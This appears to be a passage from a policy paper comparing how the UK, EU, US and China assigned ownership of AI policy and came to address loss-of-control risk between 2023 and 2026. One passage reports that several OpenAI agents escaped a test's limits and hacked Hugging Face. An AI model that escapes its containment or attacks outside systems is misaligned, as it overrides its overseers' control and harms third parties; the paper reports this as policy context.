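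In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and report to both him and the technology secretary. Hogarth was an investor who had argued that spring for slowing the race to AGI. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was focusing on the dangers of the most advanced models. Hogarth wrote that month that the ministry had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

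Ministers had promised in 2021 to take AGI seriously, and the officials in charge had since gained a new ministry, but almost nobody in it could examine an advanced model. The taskforce recruited from AI laboratories and universities on a scale the Office for AI had never been able to afford. Ord's plan had been much smaller, with three officials in the business ministry.

The same ministry owned AI policy in September as in February, but the prime minister's interest, the chairman and the budget had all changed. This sequence is consistent with Krasner's argument. But Sunak's interest had practical effects only because he also created a unit that did not have to compete for attention with broadband and doctoral places.

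In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested models and did safety research. It remained part of DSIT. Companies had agreed to let governments test their models, but only voluntarily, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the institute access before release. Access had improved by late that year, when the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

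Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would study how AI could help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's instructions changed, but its owner, most of its staff and its voluntary arrangements stayed the same. It also kept its research on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for work on alignment.

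DSIT was less successful at obtaining powers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the ministry never introduced a bill. A growth ministry might well pay for useful research but hesitate to impose duties companies would resent. But Starmer also wanted AI to drive growth and could have insisted on a bill, so his priorities explain the delay about as well as the ministry's do.

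### The break-up of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Its science and innovation work went to an enlarged business ministry, and online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture ministry. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. According to the UK government, the unit that checks investments for security risks moved from the Cabinet Office to the business ministry.

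Here AI policy did get a new owner, the Cabinet Office, which has responsibilities for national security and no industry to promote, but its first stated aims were economic. Its *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the remit of Burnham's new AI Taskforce as transforming public services and unlocking "growth and prosperity". Burnham wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution". The document covers the institute's transfer in one sentence near the end.

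The chairman, Lord Vallance, knew the arguments about neglected risks well. As chief scientific adviser in 2021, he had told the House of Lords that officials who looked only two years ahead would get the wrong answer. But in July 2026 he spoke about public services and growth, because his remit required it.

Nobody gave the danger of AI as the main reason for the move. The official explanation was that technology was the foundation of every industry and public service and did not need its own ministry. According to the Spectator's *Burnham's AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026), the culture and business secretaries both wanted parts of DSIT, Burnham split it between them, and Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, used the opportunity to gain more control over AI. This could be a textbook example of Allison's Model III, with a bargain over other things determining who owned AI policy.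 However, the article is a hostile opinion piece and names no sources for the bargaining. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, points out that few of the new prime minister's priorities, such as the cost of living and social care, seemed to involve technology.

Kanishka Narayan, previously DSIT's junior minister for AI, became minister of state for AI and began to attend Cabinet. He is based in both the Cabinet Office and the business ministry. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes the result as "centralisation without consolidation", because AI strategy and the institute moved closer to the prime minister while much of what the government needs to carry out that strategy, such as digital delivery and research, remained spread across other ministries. Narayan gained better access to the prime minister, but more senior ministers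 control the spending. The lines of authority are also tangled, since Narayan leads the taskforce but Vallance chairs it, and the taskforce reports to Narayan and Romeo while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. In September, Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that parts of the old ministry had still not been assigned to a department.

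### How human control reached the prime minister's agenda

The government's emphasis changed during the autumn. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose own ministry had just ceased to exist, questioned Narayan about the incident. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

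By October, Narayan was giving a different account of his promotion. In July he had mentioned security in half a sentence, between reindustrialisation and public services. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he said that Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table because the government had to take the risks seriously (Narayan, 2026). He also compared the institute, which by then had over a hundred technical experts, with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers before then, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a little awkward because the institute has plenty of expertise but no law to enforce.

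On 24 October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, more than the taskforce received at the start. It also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. Public bodies that study these companies' products therefore still depend on the companies' goodwill.

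Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pressed this point in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the British arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. The MPs noted that the institute is not a regulator and cannot make a company act when the two disagree about safety. They made their case as one would expect from a committee that oversees the business ministry, arguing that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. That argument led them to ask for strong powers, so an economic remit does not always produce mild proposals.

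On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. On 29 November he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes the passages of the letter that he read aloud. The institute's staff believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

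By then AI policy had been in the Cabinet Office for four months, so the move came before Burnham's new emphasis. That order fits the prediction, but the people who wrote the letter had been studying the question since 2023, when they worked for a ministry devoted to growth. They also didn't need the move to reach the prime minister, because Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had also served as his adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September.

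Burnham said he had also been influenced by speaking directly to the heads of AI companies, some of whom were worried by the pace of progress and wanted governments to intervene. He told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and investigators were looking into an attack on the welfare ministry that seemed to have used AI. In Kingdon's terms, an indicator had worsened, a focusing event had occurred, and specialists had proposals ready.

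### The EU: a new question for the same department

The European Commission's DG CONNECT, which had drafted the AI Act as a law on products, remained responsible for AI policy throughout this period. But the law changed while the Parliament and member governments negotiated it. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, and the deal of December 2023 added stricter rules for a new category of general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk".

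A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it. The developer must then test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For the first time, an EU law on AI imposed duties because of what a model could do, whatever its intended purpose.

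The legislators did this under the same Article 114, which influenced how they defined systemic risk. Such a risk is one "having a significant impact on the Union market", either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Article 114 required an argument about trade, which was easier to make after ChatGPT because companies across Europe were building products on a few large models and governments might soon have written different rules for them.

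The Commission set up the AI Office inside DG CONNECT in early 2024 and planned for about 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. One unit deals with AI safety, while others support research and help companies adopt AI. In July 2025 outside experts supervised by the office finished a code of practice that names four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control had nearly disappeared from the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

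The office can demand information and evaluate models itself, and the Act set August 2026 as the date it could start fining developers. No British or American unit had comparable powers. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before a model enters that market. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house may therefore escape much of the law.

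### The United States: one institute under two presidents

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to work out how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Within days, the department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. NIST's earlier statutes already allowed this kind of research, so the agency gained very little new legal authority. It did gain an instruction to do the work, a dedicated unit and some specialists, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

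Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that year, about a tenth of what Britain had given its taskforce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as AI being used for cyberattacks or to develop biological or chemical weapons. He also told it to assess AI systems from rival countries and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. In September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

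NIST owned the institute before and after the change, so the president's priorities explain the new instructions better than ownership does. The British government had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, although the two institutes had very different parent bodies. But both kept testing whether models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks, because their staff already knew how to run those tests.

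In 2026 the White House took on part of AI policy itself. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Trump had revoked his predecessor's reporting rules less than two years earlier. A leader can evidently change position faster than an agency can, and Trump did not need NIST to do so, though the commitments remained voluntary.

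### China: a weaker science ministry and the same regulator

In March 2023 the Chinese leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body, and made the science ministry its office. The ministry gave up several tasks, including promoting high-technology industry, which went to the industry ministry. The national ethics commission moved under the new party commission. The reorganization substantially changed the science ministry, the first owner of AI policy in China, but gave no one clear responsibility for loss of control.

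The science ministry had also taken up the regulator's question in its remaining work on ethics reviews. Under rules that took effect that December, some research needs a second review by outside experts. This includes work on algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide opinion, and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake. A general-purpose model doesn't need the second review just because it is very capable.

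The cyberspace regulator stayed in the lead, issuing rules on generative AI in July 2023 that six other bodies also signed, this time including the science ministry. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing, as recommendation algorithms did. The rules do not cover developers who offer no service to the public, so they do not apply to a laboratory that trains a powerful model only for its own research.

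The risk of losing control of AI entered official documents through technical standards. In September 2024 a national standards committee under the regulator published a voluntary framework for AI safety, which includes the possibility that future AI will escape human control. In February 2025 several universities, laboratories and state institutes, including CAICT, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to deal with their foreign counterparts. It is a network whose members each have their own staff and budget. Several bodies in China therefore share responsibility for frontier risk alongside their other work, as was the case for AI in general in 2021.

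### Which came first?

The table sorts these changes. "First" means whichever happened earlier, the change in who owned AI policy or officials or legislators taking up risks from the most capable models.

| Change | Kind | What came first | Staff, money and access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: DSIT, February 2023 | New owner | The owner, with priorities about growth | One full-time frontier researcher by June |
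| UK: taskforce and institute, 2023 | New unit, same owner | The unit; its main question changed within months | £100 million; voluntary access |
| UK: renaming, 2025 | New instructions | The question; the owner stayed the same | Largely unchanged |
| UK: Cabinet Office, July 2026 | New owner | The question, inside the institute | Over 100 technical experts; £120 million more; voluntary access |
| EU: AI Office, 2024 | New unit, same owner | The question, in negotiations over the Act | About 140 planned staff; legal powers |
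| US: institute in NIST, 2023 | New unit, same owner | The question, in a presidential order | Up to $10 million in 2024; voluntary access |
| US: renaming, 2025 | New instructions | The question; the owner stayed the same | Voluntary access |
| US: White House task force, 2026 | New unit near the president | The question, already at NIST | Voluntary commitments by six companies |
| China: science ministry, 2023 | Old owner reorganised | The reorganisation, for wider reasons | No dedicated unit; filings for public services |

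No new ministry in these cases was created with loss of control as its main task. DSIT's creation came closest in time to a change of question, but Sunak gave the ministry other priorities and changed the taskforce's question several months later. When the Cabinet Office took over in 2026, it inherited the question along with the staff. The prediction about new owners therefore fits these cases poorly, at least if "owner" means the ministry.

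The explanation works better for units. Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted through three prime ministers, two parent departments and a change of name, and its staff have worked on loss of control throughout. Sunak's original instruction can't fully explain this, because he left office in July 2024. Once a government has hired a hundred people who know how to test advanced models, they produce results that need a response, such as the institute's finding that the best open models match the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The officials who wrote about AGI in 2021 had nobody to run such tests, so they had no comparable results to show a minister.

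## How much ownership explains, against rival accounts

Governments mostly took up the question of losing control of AI without first moving AI policy to a new ministry. Ministry ownership therefore may not explain why they didn't take it up before 2023. Leaders may have wanted growth, advisers may have thought AGI was too far off, or officials may have sensibly preferred to work on harms they could prove.

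### The case for ownership

Ownership can matter even if nobody suppressed a warning. Officials in a growth ministry choose many of the experts the minister hears from and many of the options the minister sees. After a few years, the minister may sincerely believe that loss of control is a remote worry, and the ministry may employ nobody who could check whether that is true.

On this view, ownership helped produce the causes that rival accounts cite. Leaders wanted growth, advisers sounded relaxed and evidence of danger was thin partly because of who worked on AI and whom they consulted. This makes the account powerful but hard to refute, since its defenders can treat almost any fact that seems to count against it as another effect of ownership.

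A narrower claim is that if Theresa May had given AI policy in 2018 to officials whose job was to prevent disasters, with the same money and access to experts as the Office for AI, they would have put noticeably more people to work on loss of control. No government tried this. Britain's Civil Contingencies Secretariat prepared for disasters, but it did not own AI policy and relied on other departments to propose risks. The American security commission on AI could have considered loss of control, but its mission was to keep the country ahead in AI. Their neglect of AGI is therefore only weak evidence against the ownership explanation.

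### Leaders who wanted growth

On the selection account, leaders gave AI to economic ministries because they wanted growth, so ownership resulted from their priorities. If so, the leader's aim should come before the choice of ministry, and a new leader should be able to get the same ministry to ask new questions.

In Britain, May's government named AI as a promising industry before it had any unit for AI. The White House science office shifted its focus from research leadership to civil rights when Biden replaced Trump.

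But the selection account works only if someone chose which body would own AI policy. The White House science office dated from 1976 and was the obvious home for a new technology. The European Commission's DG CONNECT was already funding AI research when heads of government asked for a policy. There is little sign that anyone except the European Parliament considered a less growth-minded alternative to these bodies, and the Parliament's proposal for a separate agency was not adopted. Leaders also did not always get what they asked for, as von der Leyen found with her promised law on ethics.

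Circumstances may limit the choice as well. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, compared eight countries by income, research capacity and ethical risk to explain why some governments concentrate power over AI in central agencies while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. Rich countries tended to spread power if their research was strong and concentrate it if their research was weak. Eight countries are few for testing three factors, and a concentrated system could be led by either a business ministry or a security agency. Still, the results suggest that leaders inherit some of the conditions that determine who governs AI.

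### Advisers who thought AGI was distant

Perhaps any ministry would have neglected loss of control, because its advisers would have told it that AGI was decades away. If this belief was the cause, bodies with very different missions should have neglected the question equally and taken it up once the belief changed, whoever owned AI policy.

The White House's science council and the security commission had little else in common, but both thought general AI was decades away. Within about fifteen months of ChatGPT's release, NIST had an institute for testing advanced models and DG CONNECT had an office to supervise them.

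Officials had certainly heard of the idea, so the obstacle was disbelief more than ignorance. Radu (2021) observed in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* that public discussion of AI had long been tied to concepts such as superintelligence.

What officials believed explains less about how they responded to an uncertain forecast. The survey of researchers in the White House's 2016 report suggested that general AI might well arrive by 2040, a good reason to start hiring specialists before 2023. The science council relied on private-sector experts instead, and an office with a different mission might have asked different people. In Brussels, though, the sceptics in the Commission's expert group won without any visible help from officials.

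An agency's mission also mattered after beliefs had changed. American security bodies responded differently from one another, which suggests that believing AGI is near can lead an agency to take up the subject but does not determine which question it asks.

### Harms that officials could show and treat

The most charitable explanation is that officials used limited time well. Michigan's unemployment software had falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, while no loss of control of an AGI had yet occurred. On this account, officials should work on harms that they have evidence of and can remedy, and turn to advanced models once tests or incidents provide evidence to act on.

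Much of the record fits this account. The British data-ethics centre advised on a contact-tracing app during a pandemic, and Canada's Treasury Board wrote rules for decisions that people could already appeal. British and American testers later focused on cyberattacks and weapons, which they could design tests for.

The budgets fit less well with the idea that proven harm set the priorities. If it had, we would expect Britain to have given its data-ethics centre more than about 1 percent of the value of the AI sector deal. Canada was also slow to list the systems its own departments used, although those systems affected people every day. Officials therefore neglected some demonstrable harms too, and growth competed for their attention more than bias did.

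Sound priorities are also a better reason for refusing a large programme than a small one. A year of Ord's proposed AI unit would have cost roughly a quarter of one percent of what the government later gave its taskforce. The unit might have found nothing, but officials who wait for evidence about advanced models must rely on others to produce it unless they employ people who can examine them.

The reasons officials held their priorities don't show whether those priorities were right. A business ministry could have been right to put bias ahead of AGI in 2019 even if it did so only because bias threatened sales.

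### The four predictions against the cases

The table compares the predictions about ownership with the cases, and marks where the evidence cannot separate ownership from its rivals.

| Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly | Can the evidence separate the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners restate AI risk as something their existing powers can treat | US budget office's cost-benefit guidance; three Chinese readings of "controllable"; AI as a product in the EU | A British Lords committee had similar priorities but no ministry to defend; NIST advised developers to stop work on systems with catastrophic risks | No. Sound priorities would produce much the same result, because existing powers suited existing harms |
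| A question outside every remit gets little work | Volcanic ash in Britain; the EU's unassigned reviews of long-term risk | Chinese rules on food couriers' hours | Partly. Belief cannot explain volcanic ash, but it explains AGI about as well as ownership does |
| Agencies that share AI each ask their own question | China's three agencies; three Commission departments; German ministries in the press | Science offices, business ministries and armed forces all neglected loss of control | Partly. Selection struggles with the differences, but belief explains the shared neglect |
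| A new owner brings new questions | Britain's 2023 taskforce, if a new unit counts as an owner | Britain's new ministry in 2023; the Cabinet Office in 2026; the US science office, which changed its question under the same owner | Yes, against ownership by a ministry. Selection and belief both do better, and the cases cannot separate those two |

China's agencies are the best evidence for the ownership explanation. A general belief that AGI was distant can't explain why three agencies under the same leader did such different work. Selection can explain why the cyberspace regulator's answer became binding, but not why there were three answers to choose from.

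ChatGPT's release came closest to an experiment, because it reached every government at once while most of them kept AI policy in the same ministry. Several of those ministries then changed what they worked on, which counts against a strict version of the ownership account. But the release doesn't show which rival account is right, because it made advisers expect AGI sooner, gave leaders a political reason to talk about danger, and gave officials an actual system to examine.

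### What studies of national strategies measured

A handful of governments is too small a sample to settle a dispute among four accounts, so it makes sense to look at larger ones. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) coded the strategies of 22 countries and the EU, recording all 1,829 measures the governments proposed. Financial instruments were the largest group, with 941 measures, while laws and other direct regulation had 158.

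They then scored each strategy from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to four kinds of state. An "entrepreneurial" state actively promotes AI, and a "regulatory" one actively controls its risks. The other two kinds leave more to markets or to industry's own rules. Ten strategies resembled both the entrepreneurial and regulatory types. China scored 0.71 as entrepreneurial and 0.75 as regulatory, and Germany scored 0.75 and 0.63. The United States was closer to the two hands-off types, at 0.58 and 0.57. Most governments evidently saw no need to choose between promoting AI and controlling it. This weakens any version of the ownership account in which a ministry that promotes AI ignores its risks.

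Djeffal and colleagues also counted 400 measures, about 22 percent, that mentioned responsibility for AI's effects on society. The share varied widely between countries but had little to do with the type of state. Under a simple selection account, we would expect a closer connection, with governments that prefer free markets paying less attention to responsibility.

However, we can infer little about loss of control from these results. "Responsibility" included protecting rights, consulting the public and using AI for worthy ends, so a government could score well without considering catastrophe. A large investment programme and a small information campaign each counted as one measure. The sample also left out Britain, whose strategy appeared after data collection ended in 2020.

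Most importantly, Djeffal and colleagues did not code which ministry issued each strategy. A rough check is possible for a few countries, and Finland and Japan show the opposite of what a simple ownership account would predict. According to NordForsk's *Annex 2*, Finland's economics ministry published the country's strategy in 2017 and wanted AI and robotics to be cornerstones of Finnish companies' success. Yet Djeffal and colleagues put Finland among the countries where 30 to 40 percent of measures mentioned responsibility, while Japan, whose strategy came from a council serving the whole government, was below average. Two countries can't establish a general pattern, and Finland updated its strategy in 2019, so the two sources may describe different editions.

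Studies that group countries by region or political tradition disagree. Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, found that EU countries stressed control while Britain, Ireland and the United States stressed promotion. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and found EU members in different groups. France and Germany leaned towards ethics and regulation, while Denmark, Italy and Sweden were in a growth-oriented group with the United States. They also noted that America's 2025 action plan and its March 2026 proposals for legislation would belong in different places. A document's purpose can therefore change its content even under the same government, which would complicate any comparison of ministries.

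Recent studies have larger samples but still test explanations other than ownership. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used language models, with human checks, to analyse strategies from 86 countries and relate their content to income, region, type of regime and AI capacity. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identified twelve objectives and found that national security appeared in 45 percent of strategies and that countries' priorities varied with their traditions of government. Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026) compared 25 countries on eight themes, none of which was catastrophic risk, and found that support for innovation still dominated in strategies issued up to June 2025. Most strategies did not show that ChatGPT had changed beliefs, although a country with no leading developer may have changed its beliefs and still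 seen little it could do.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the issuing ministry predicts what a strategy contains. *Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper on how ideology, legal authority and capacity shape American agencies' rules on AI, comes closest, but it compares agencies within one country, not the owners of national strategies.

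Such a test would be fairly easy to begin, since *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) already lists the issuing agencies for several countries, including the science ministries of Spain and South Korea. The hard part would be separating the ministry's influence from that of the leader who chose it. Researchers would need countries that changed the issuing ministry between two editions while the same leader stayed in office, and would have to count budgets and deadlines as well as themes. They might also find too little variety, because few governments have asked a disaster or security agency to write their AI strategy.

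The German study by Lemke and colleagues offers the closest evidence so far, but it relied on newspapers for the ministries' statements. Newspapers supplied only 578 of the study's statements, and many of those came from other speakers. The parliamentary results raise a further problem for the ownership account, because opposition parties had no ministries but still connected AI with their usual concerns, such as the environment for the Greens and crime for the far-right AfD. People may interpret a new technology in terms of what they already care about, whether or not they have a remit.

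Lemke and colleagues compared how prominent each issue was in the German strategy and in public debate. The strategy's priorities correlated at 0.9 with those in the government's consultation but only 0.51 with those in parliament (1 would be a perfect match). Companies and business groups were more active in the consultation than citizens' groups. We would expect this if ministries mainly hear from the people they already deal with. But respondents were commenting on parts of the planned strategy, so they may have repeated priorities the ministries had already set.

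### Noticing a risk and working on it

These studies mostly measure what governments wrote. A leader or official can notice a risk just by hearing of it and thinking it deserves attention, but somebody needs staff, time and a duty to report back to work on it.

By 2021, American, Chinese and British bodies responsible for research or growth had all written about the long-term risks of advanced AI, so ownership did not stop governments from noticing these risks. It may have influenced how much importance each body gave them.

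Strategy drafters may also mention danger for effect. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies and spent six months observing three committees drafting them. They found that drafters deliberately used emotional language, setting fear against hope to make readers feel that action was urgent. A warning in a strategy is therefore weak evidence that anyone is responsible for dealing with the danger.

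Organisation seems to matter more at the next stage. In *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg and Trondal found that Nordic governments adopted the European Commission's way of describing AI, but that differences in their organisational capacity shaped what they did with it. The *2026 Parallel Audit on AI*, for which auditors in Poland, Romania, Switzerland and other countries used a shared list of more than 92 questions, similarly found that strategies led to action more effectively where ownership and coordination between ministries were clear. Well-run governments may simply be better at both assigning ownership and carrying out strategies, and clear ownership by a growth ministry could just mean faster growth measures. Even so, both findings suggest that governments find it easier to copy an idea than to build the means to act on it.

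Events in Britain and the United States support this distinction. NIST already had the authority to study advanced models, and Britain's Office for AI was responsible for coordinating work on long-term risks, but neither government built a team to test such models until its leader ordered and funded one.

In these cases, a team with a budget and a defined task mattered more as an owner than the ministry above it. Selection explains how the British team came to exist, but ownership better explains why its work outlasted the prime minister who had wanted it.

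A team can still lose its purpose if ministers lose interest in its work, as happened to Britain's data-ethics centre. The AI Security Institute has done better so far, perhaps because its staff also test whether models can help with cyberattacks, which every government since Sunak's has had reason to worry about.
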